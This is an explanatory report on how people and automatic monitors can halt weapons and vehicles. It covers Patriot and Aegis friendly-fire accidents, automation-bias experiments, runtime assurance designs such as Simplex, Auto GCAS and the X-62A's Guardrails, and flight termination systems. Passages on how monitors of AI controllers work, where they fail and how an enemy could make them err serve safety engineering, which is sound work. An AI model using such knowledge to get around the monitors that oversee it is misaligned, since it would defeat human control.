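Machine builders usually leave an emergency stop uncovered and put covers or locks on the controls that start dangerous motion. On a ship under attack, though, accidentally pressing an uncovered button could let a missile through. But the crew had only half a second to spare before a launch against the low missile, and a cover that takes half a second to lift would use up that margin. A reasonable compromise would be an uncovered button for holding fire on one track and a cover or key for shutting down the whole system.

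The stop signal also needs to bypass the fault it is meant to correct. If an operator selects "hold fire" on a screen, the order may pass through the malfunctioning computer. The Aegis fire-inhibit key avoids this by disabling the weapons in hardware.

Industrial stop circuits usually carry a current while the machine is allowed to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the machine, so a cut cable or a dead power supply stops it too. If a stop instead needs power to work, a power failure disables it, and the crew may not find out until they press the button.

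The fail-safe version is awkward on a warship because one severed cable would disable its weapons. Engineers could run two cables along different routes, each with its own power supply, and let the weapons fire while either carries current. If an attack had a 1% chance of cutting each cable, independently, it would have only a 0.01% chance of cutting both. But a halt would then require breaking both circuits, so one stuck switch could leave the weapons able to fire.

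Operators must also know what their controls will do. In 2003, an officer's order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18. The officer either did not know that the Patriot battery was in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. A display of each battery's mode next to the launcher control might have prevented the mistake.

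### Who may order a halt?

On a military firing range, anyone who sees something dangerous may call a cease-fire, but only the person in charge may order firing to begin. Letting anyone call a halt helps a crew stop more mistakes. Suppose three people watch an engagement and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing a mistake in time. The crew stops 60% of mistakes if only one of them may halt the system, and 94% (1 − 0.4³) if any of them may.

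The same rule also produces more unnecessary halts. If each person would wrongly halt 5% of correct engagements, the three together would halt about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). These halts would do little harm in a peacetime exercise but a lot during an attack. The 94% figure is also too high if all three people look at the same faulty display. A defence could let anyone hold fire on a single track and reserve broader halts for the commander.

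Authority to fire can also become too narrow. Hawley reports that after the second accident in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, withdrew their permission to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific approval, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The change effectively took Patriot out of the war, although luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

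### Remote crews, allies and many weapons at once

A crew far from its weapon can work in safety and may have better information, but every halt it orders depends on a communications link. The crew also cannot turn a key on the launcher or see the site directly. A good arrangement would give people at the launcher their own off switch, so that they could still halt the weapon if the link failed.

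Allied forces often share an *air picture*, the combined display of everything their sensors are tracking. If one unit mislabels a friendly jet as hostile, the error can spread to every unit that uses the picture. But each country commands its own weapons, so one ally generally cannot stop another from firing. An American controller who recognised the three F-15Es over Kuwait could have warned the Kuwaitis but presumably could not have disabled their missiles. Allies could agree in advance that any member may mark a track "do not engage" and that everyone's software will then block automatic fire at it until a person has checked. An enemy who broke into the network could misuse this marker, so it would need strong authentication.

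The number of weapons per operator matters as much as distance. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report that the US Navy wanted operators of its Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect missiles in flight, and foresaw up to 128 missiles in one strike. If an operator took four seconds to notice and judge a problem with each missile, checking all 128 once would take about eight and a half minutes. In the earlier glider example, the crew had 160 seconds to hold fire, enough for one person to make about five 30-second checks in a row. A sixth doubtful track in that time would need another operator or an automatic rule.

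### Experiments on following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer more than its accuracy justifies. It can produce *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they fail to act because the computer raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's advice even when it deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the crew of the Vincennes, who disregarded correct data from Aegis.

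Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles. Sixty-four engineering undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. They then chose which missile to send to a newly discovered target, using a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. Each student did the task once with the computer's ranking of the options and once without it. For half of them, the briefing included intelligence that made the computer's top recommendation wrong, and the computer could not take that intelligence into account.

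The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.222). They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The second p-value is less reliable than it looks because it comes from McNemar's test, which is for paired answers, and the right and wrong recommendations appear to have gone to different students.

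The result still influenced the design. Cummings and Guerlain let the computer do the laborious search, which had clear rules, for every missile that could reach the new target, but removed its recommendation of which one to send. The equivalent for a halt would be software that gathers the evidence about a doubtful track and leaves the judgment to the crew.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly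 tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice, and somewhat more often when the source was described as well tested. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

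Switching answers is an imperfect measure of bias, because accepting correct advice is not a mistake. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice pictures, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence of how skilled operators would behave.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. The study's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets also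 switched answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was not, but the description made almost no difference to the young civilians.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment cannot establish that. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right during practice against 52% for the civilians. A difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this and for knowledge of AI, but it cannot account for everything that distinguishes West Point cadets from young people in nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the civilians had done the survey three years earlier.

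The study probably overstates how often both groups rejected correct AI advice, which it puts at about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. It counts cadets as averse to algorithms if they kept their first answer when the advice was correct, apparently even if that answer already agreed with the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds. The study analysed 516, so it seems to have left almost nobody out.

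These experiments also measured only errors of commission. An operator who has to halt a weapon is at least as likely to make an error of omission, letting a mistaken engagement continue when no warning appears on the screen. A newer experiment on supervising drones, *Don't blame me* (2026), comes closer to this situation but still begins with an alarm. Participants without drone training watched videos of flights, and after the alarm they had ten seconds to watch and then up to seven to choose an action or reject all the options. Those 17 seconds are longer than the whole engagement with the low missile.

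*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that US service members' trust in AI partners depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Surveys of serving personnel measure attitudes rather than behaviour, however, and an officer who answers carefully may still follow a wrong missile symbol on a night shift. No published experiment has tested whether trained air-defence crews, working as a team at their own consoles, can stop a mistaken shot when they have only seconds to do so.

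### Hawley's account of Patriot crews

The closest substitute is Hawley's account of how the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat, and its commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

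That changed after the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was convinced that automatic mode worked, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley described the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a member of the Army's investigation team told him after the 2003 accidents that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

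Hawley argues that supervising an automatic system takes more training than operating one by hand. A supervisor mostly watches, and so loses the skills that a manual operator practises all day by identifying and engaging targets. The supervisor must also know enough about how the software classifies objects to recognise when it is wrong, and must take over in the unusual cases that it handles badly, which are the hardest to simulate in training. With a poorly trained crew, Hawley writes, the result is "a de facto fully automated system".

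Operators must also stay alert for emergencies that rarely come. The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described a Patriot shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's classic test, participants watched a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

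In response to the accidents, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, put similar incidents into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software went off script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake. His argument rests on long observation and the wider research on automation rather than on a controlled comparison of well-trained and poorly trained crews. It does not establish how much training would be enough, and Hawley doubts that anyone knows.

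### Does automation still reduce errors overall?

A defender of automation could accept all of this and still argue that people would do worse by hand. Suppose 20 missiles attack a group of ships, and each one that gets through kills 50 people. If a crew working by hand stops 14 and an automatic system stops 18, the automatic system saves 200 more lives. Even if it also shot down a friendly jet with a crew of two, it would be a far better choice.

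The reply is strong for a heavy attack, and Hawley largely agrees with it. He accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because crews who distrusted the system and checked each shot would be overwhelmed. But if the automatic system shot down an airliner with 300 people aboard during the same attack, it would kill more people than it saved. When there is no attack, the system saves nobody, and any mistaken shot does only harm. Automation can therefore reduce total harm over a whole war but increase it during the long quiet periods, when crews are also least alert.

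### How to help people halt correctly

*Showing the reasons for a shot.* Cowen and Williams recommend displaying the steps of the computer's decision and making operators question them. Instead of a bare missile symbol, a screen could show that the object matches a missile in speed but not in height, or that the ship's own identification equipment has a fault. A study of aircraft icing that Cummings and Guerlain describe offers some evidence for this approach. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft rather than give the pilot instructions.

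Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that took a lot of mental effort to follow made misplaced trust more likely. Nobody will read through six conditions in a 13-second engagement, so the display would have to highlight the weakest one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training cannot replace good design.

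An operator who meets one dangerous false track a year has almost no chance to learn from experience when to halt the system. A weekly drill would give about 50 chances a year to practise. The drills should include cases in which the computer is wrong, because a review of experiments cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. They should also include simulated attacks, because a crew that halted every time would handle every false alarm correctly but let every missile through.

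*Protecting people who halt wrongly.* Psychologists find that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. Under a veto, letting the computer fire counts as doing nothing, while halting it is an action traceable to a particular officer. An officer who halts a justified engagement and loses a ship may therefore expect more blame than one who lets a mistaken engagement continue. This could discourage officers from halting when the object might be an airliner.

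Punishing people who fail to halt may be an unfair way to correct this. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. The recommendation implies that Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, which the Army manuals described earlier don't make clear. A diagram in Hawley's report indicates that they can, but not how or until when. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. A fairer rule would judge both kinds of mistake by what the person could have known at the time. It would affect behaviour only if commanders announced it beforehand.

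Recording the halts that worked would also help, because without those records instructors can teach crews only from cases that ended badly. In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. That makes the limits set before an engagement more important. A ship's officers could review those limits at every change of shift and whenever the ship approached an air route, and keep automatic fire off unless there was a reason to turn it on.

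People who set limits can also trust the computer too much, for example by accepting a manufacturer's error rate from tests in empty airspace. But unlike a crew under attack, they have time to ask where the figure came from and to get a second opinion.

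## How can an automatic monitor stop a system too fast for people?

An officer can barely begin to react in the last half second before a mistaken launch, but a computer can check a list of conditions hundreds of times. A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately verified program that watches a more complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a limit, an approach engineers call *runtime assurance*. This approach suits learned components because the safety proof covers only the software around them. Most of the public evidence comes from aircraft, cars and robots, so its value for missiles is partly an inference.

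### Guarding complex software with simple software

The best-known design is Simplex, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha illustrates it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or change any item. A checking program then reads through the result once. If the list is out of order, or the fast program has overrun its time limit, the slow program does the sorting instead, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

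A vehicle with a Simplex design has four parts:

- A *complex controller*, which may be a neural network, does the main job.
- A *backup controller* does much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe.
- A *monitor* predicts whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after the next command.
- A *switch* passes the command on if so, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

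Some outputs, such as a sorted list, are easy to check, but a monitor may have no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking where the command would leave the vehicle instead. The monitor allows the command if the backup controller could still control the vehicle from there. He cites the Boeing 777, with its sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

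*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers built on large AI models, requires the backup to be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety. The backup does not have to finish the mission. Engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time. On a missile, this probably means putting the monitor and backup on a separate processor, so that a crash in the AI software could not freeze them too.

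### The last state from which the backup can recover

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no rule now. The smaller *safe set* contains only the states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules.

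For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the condition for being in the safe set is

v² ≤ 2ad

At 100 mph (44.7 metres per second) and a braking rate of 8 m/s², the car needs 125 metres to stop. The monitor must start braking before the car gets closer than that to an obstacle, even though the road between them is still clear.

The same idea works for any vehicle. Let x be its state, meaning its position, speed, heading and so on, and let B(t, x) be the state it would reach t seconds after the backup took over. Then x is safe if

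B(t, x) breaks no limit for any t ≥ 0

Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates the state x′ that the vehicle would reach one time step later. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a single rule for switching. If x′ is safe, the vehicle follows the complex controller; otherwise, it follows the backup.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because every command the monitor passes keeps the vehicle in the set, and so does the backup, by definition. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating it. But the proof assumes that the sensors report the true state, that the model predicts the vehicle's motion accurately and that the switch acts in time.

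A computer can simulate the backup for only a limited period, so it checks that the vehicle ends that period in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in level circles. A hypersonic glider has no such state because it has no engine and must come down. Its backup can only steer it towards a safe place to land or trigger an automatic flight termination system.

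### How speed lengthens the prediction

A vehicle with speed v and sideways acceleration a turns in a circle of radius v²/a. At 5 g, or about 49 m/s², an aircraft flying at 250 m/s has a turning radius of 1.3 km. A hypersonic vehicle at 1,800 m/s, about seven times as fast, has a turning radius of 66 km, which is 52 times as large.

Suppose each vehicle is heading straight for the edge of a zone it must not enter, and its backup maneuver is a 5 g turn away.

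| | Aircraft at 250 m/s | Vehicle at 1,800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edge at which the turn must begin | 1.3 km | 66 km |
| Time left before crossing the edge | 5 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Duration of the quarter-turn that the monitor must predict | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Overshoot if the vehicle manages only 4 g | 0.3 km | 17 km |
| Position error from an unexpected acceleration of 0.1 m/s² during the turn | 3 m | about 170 m |

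The bottom two rows show why the monitor needs a wider safety margin as well as earlier intervention. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. A real glider may also be unable to turn at 5 g in the thin air where it spends most of its flight. At 2 g its turn radius would be 165 km, so a monitor guarding a narrow corridor might have to intervene as soon as the flight began.

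Avoiding a building takes much less room than staying out of a large zone. Missing the building by 500 metres at 5 g takes about 4.5 seconds at either speed, by the earlier formula ½at². The hypersonic vehicle covers 8 km in that time, compared with 66 km for staying out of the zone. Engineers can therefore gain far more time by choosing an easier backup, such as steering towards nearby empty ground, than by speeding up the monitor's computer. This works only if empty ground is within reach and somebody has mapped it before launch.

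### The F-16's ground collision system

The best-documented monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. In this system, the pilot is the complex controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

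According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order reflects how pilots would react to mistakes. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them without its protection.

To decide when the monitor should act, engineers defined the *time available* as the time left before a recovery would be too late. If a recovery started with zero time available, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

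In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed the danger in time but could only tell him over the radio to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

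Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may simply be older. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into the ground. Neither source is independent, because the laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system together, and a count of saves does not establish a success rate. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

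Failures are harder to count. The executive summary of the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal 2018 crash describes a display pilot who lost consciousness and hit the ground about five seconds later. It does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash alone is not evidence that the system failed. By design, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also depends on GPS and stored terrain data, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so it presumably cannot avoid a new tower missing from its map.

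Auto GCAS must also stand down if a system it depends on fails. If it had a wrong reading of which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The choice would be harder if a weapon's monitor failed, because standing down would leave the AI unsupervised, but blocking every shot could leave a ship undefended.

An aircraft can nearly always pull up without harm, and the ground does not move or resemble anything else. A missile defence faces targets that move and can resemble other objects, and its obvious backup, holding fire, may mean losing the ship. The developers' concern about false alarms still applies, because a crew that has seen a monitor block a justified shot may switch it off before the next attack.

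### AI-flown test aircraft

The U.S. Air Force has used layered protection to fly unproven AI on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The aircraft made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for the military research agency DARPA, including dogfights against a human-flown F-16. Two pilots aboard monitored the systems but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the pilots could disengage the AI independently.

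Automatic "safety trips", which predated the AI, also protected the aircraft from dangerous manoeuvres. Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team left these unchanged while letting "completely unproven robots" fly. As a result, the team could rate every test as no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16. Engineers also wrote safety rules into the AI software. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

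The automatic layer mattered because the pilots could not have corrected every error in time. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the campaign and sometimes retrained the AI overnight. They could not have proved each version safe that quickly, but they could keep the same safety trips.

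The 21 flights are good evidence that engineers can test learned controllers safely, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because the AI fought an aircraft that everyone had already identified.

In September 2024, the X-62A tested a monitor called Guardrails, which takes over gradually instead of switching. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give its formula:

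command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where h measures how far inside the safe set the aircraft is and β controls how sharply the monitor takes over. λ is close to 0 deep inside the set, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn.

In 14 tests, a human pilot challenged limits on position, altitude and g-force, often by trying to break them. The aircraft never crossed a position or altitude limit, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the model simplified how its controls behave. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the monitor intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. Singletary co-founded a company that develops such systems, but the team reported these flaws. The tests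 did not include an AI pilot, although Guardrails works the same way whether a person or an AI gives the commands.

Blending commands works for steering because an aircraft can turn half as hard. An interceptor launch can't be partly carried out, so a monitor on the firing circuit would still have to switch between commands instead of blending them.

Several vehicles are harder to protect than one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that engineers then have to consider how independently operating controllers interact. For example, if two interceptors both turned away from an airliner, their backups could steer them into each other, even if each backup would be safe alone.

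### Can a monitor check the target?

An interceptor fired at an airliner by mistake can stay within every limit set for it. A monitor can check position, speed, zone, time and the number of shots because engineers can define safe values for them, but engineers have no comparable definition of "hostile". If a simple, verified program could reliably recognise hostile objects, the defence could use it instead of AI for that task.

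The sorting example suggests a way around this problem, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it. One simple check is whether an aircraft sends a valid coded reply identifying it as friendly. But a missing reply does not mean the aircraft is hostile, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

Current research mostly covers monitors that check measurable conditions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier work concentrated on the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its monitor goes further, checking whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These conditions are also measurable. A weapon's monitor could similarly block an attack within a set distance of a listed hospital, but it could not recognise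 an unlisted one.

The accidents described earlier offer a rough test of this limit. In each case below, the monitor could block the shot but could check only measurements.

| Case | Possible check | Would it have stopped the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Is the object as fast as an anti-radiation missile? | Probably, if the radar measured its speed correctly |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Does the track move like a ballistic missile? | Probably not, because the computer had already reported one |
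| Gettysburg, 2024 | Does the object fly like an anti-ship cruise missile? | Probably not, because a jet can fly at similar speeds and heights |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Is the aircraft really descending? | Probably, because Aegis had recorded it climbing |
| South African gun, 2007 | Is the barrel outside its permitted sector? | Possibly, if its angle sensor and firing cut-off still worked |

These answers benefit from hindsight, because the right check is easier to choose after an accident. Still, they suggest that a monitor helps most when the claim about the target conflicts with a measurement. When the measurements are wrong, or fit the wrong identity, a monitor needs more information. A monitor could also have been fast enough for the South African gun, which would have fired only about two more rounds if its firing circuit had been cut off in a tenth of a second.

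### Independent sensors

A monitor can get extra information from a sensor that works differently. Suppose radar software mistakes one harmless aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and an infrared sensor makes the same mistake once in 100. If their errors are independent and the system fires only when both report a missile, it will fire at one harmless aircraft in 100,000. But if one in ten of the radar's errors has a cause that always misleads the infrared sensor too, the rate rises to about one in 9,000. Requiring both sensors to agree also means the system will fail to fire at some real missiles, as extra conditions in a doctrine statement do.

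An infrared sensor might reveal a radar fault that gave an airliner the speed of a hypersonic missile, without having to recognise either object. Air that comes to rest against the nose of a vehicle heats up by roughly 1,500°C at 1,800 m/s, compared with about 30°C for an airliner at 250 m/s. However, cloud could block the sensor's view, and a jet's hot exhaust could cause a false reading. The sensor also could not distinguish a hostile hypersonic missile from a friendly one.

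When two instruments disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe. Air Education and Training Command's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a 2023 accident in which an F-16's main instruments failed in thick cloud. The pilot became disoriented while relying on a standby instrument that contradicted the others. A weapon could hold fire whenever its sensors disagreed, but an enemy could then try to make them disagree. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees assume the monitor makes no errors or only random ones, whereas an enemy would choose the errors.

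### Voting

Designers can let several programs vote on what the object is instead of adding sensors. If three neural networks each make a mistake 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 1% of the time, no better than a single network. Networks trained on the same pictures are likely to make at least some of the same mistakes.

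Shared mistakes occur even in conventional software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

According to Foo's summary, Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* argues that dividing effort among several versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its architecture, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than diversity. But no such core is known for target identification. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which uses a group of AI models to approve changes to cloud computers, accepts that a vote about meaning gives only probabilistic assurance. Voting can reduce mistakes, but it does not provide the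 kind of guarantee that the safe-set argument gives for position and speed.

### Confidence thresholds

A monitor can also block a shot when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A displayed confidence of 99.3% means little unless engineers have checked many such predictions. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past cases instead of trusting the AI's figure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the method to warnings for test pilots, using simulated flights to calibrate when they should sound.

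To set a threshold that blocks no more than a fraction α of justified shots on average, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of real missiles, or 999 for a limit of one in 1,000. With only the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in the 2003 war as examples, the method could guarantee a limit no lower than one in ten. Simulated missiles could supply more examples, but the guarantee would then hold only as far as the simulation was realistic.

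Records of harmless aircraft are much easier to collect. Engineers could use recordings of the thousands of coalition sorties in the same war to set a strict limit on how often a harmless aircraft would pass the threshold. They would know much less about how often the same threshold would block a shot at a real missile. The limit for harmless aircraft would also hold only if future flights resembled the recorded ones, and the aircraft most at risk may be those with a broken transponder or an unusual flight path. A confidence threshold is therefore useful as an extra check that can block a shot, but passing it should not be enough to justify firing.

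## How is a hypersonic vehicle stopped in flight?

Stopping a hypersonic glider in flight means choosing where it comes down and whether it lands whole or in pieces. Most public experience with this comes from test ranges, where *range safety* staff protect people from vehicles that stray off course. They rely on a *flight termination system*, which ends the flight of a dangerous vehicle on command or automatically.

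### Command destruct

In the older arrangement, a safety officer on the ground decides whether to end the flight. Radars and onboard instruments measure the vehicle's position and speed, and a computer calculates its *instantaneous impact point*, where it would land if it lost all thrust and lift at that moment. A display shows this point moving across a map. Planners draw *destruct lines* on the map before the flight, far enough from towns that debris from a vehicle destroyed at the line should not reach anyone. If the impact point touches a line, the officer ends the flight.

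Ignoring air resistance, a vehicle flying level at speed v and height h lands at a distance of

v × √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 1,800 m/s and a height of 30 km, the fall takes 78 seconds and the vehicle lands about 140 km ahead. Drag shortens the distance, so real range computers allow for it.

The officer's order travels as a coded radio signal, usually at 421, 425 or 428 MHz on American ranges. The design rulebook those ranges share, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), requires the receiver to accept an "arm" command before it acts on a "terminate" command. In one scheme, each command is a different pair of tones, so stray interference is unlikely to produce both in the right order. On the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, the signal set off charges that cut open the motor casing along 70% of its length,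 according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*.

Range staff operate the controls, and the team whose vehicle is flying may not activate the system without their approval. This gives the decision to people with less to lose if the test ends early.

The officer can still make a mistake, either by terminating a flight unnecessarily or by failing to terminate a dangerous one. Writing in *Aerospace America*, the journalist O'Callaghan describes a Rocket Lab launch in May 2017 that a safety officer terminated after losing contact with the rocket. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket drifted off course and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. A retired American officer told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination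 system but China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

### Moving the decision on board

An *autonomous flight termination system* puts the safety officer's rules into computers on the vehicle. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to terminate a flight, whereas an autonomous system takes milliseconds. The system also keeps working after the vehicle passes over the horizon.

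Range staff write the mission rules and load them before launch. NASA's software library builds them from four general types, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. A threshold rule can end the flight if the vehicle turns too fast or heads in the wrong direction. A boundary rule checks whether a point lies inside a closed shape on the map. Rules can also cover missing data by limiting how long the vehicle may fly without a valid position, so that the time runs out before it could reach a prohibited area.

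Suppose a vehicle is flying level at 1,800 m/s at an altitude of 30 km, with a boundary 20 km to the right of its planned path. A stuck control surface starts accelerating it to the right at 2 g.

1. A satellite navigation receiver and an inertial unit, which works out motion from accelerometers and gyroscopes, each report the vehicle's position and velocity. The computer rejects readings that are impossible or out of date.
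2. The computer predicts the impact point, here with the simple formula above.
3. It checks whether the point is still inside the boundary. One method is to draw a line from the point to somewhere far away and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the point is inside.
4. After about 12 seconds, the impact point crosses the boundary. The vehicle itself has moved only 1.4 km sideways, but it now has a sideways speed of 240 m/s, which would carry it almost another 19 km during a 78-second fall.
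5. The computer may wait for two more readings that agree, so that one bad reading cannot destroy a healthy vehicle. At ten readings a second, this takes 0.2 seconds.
6. The software changes its output to "arm" and then to "destruct", and a separate circuit fires the charges or moves the control surfaces.

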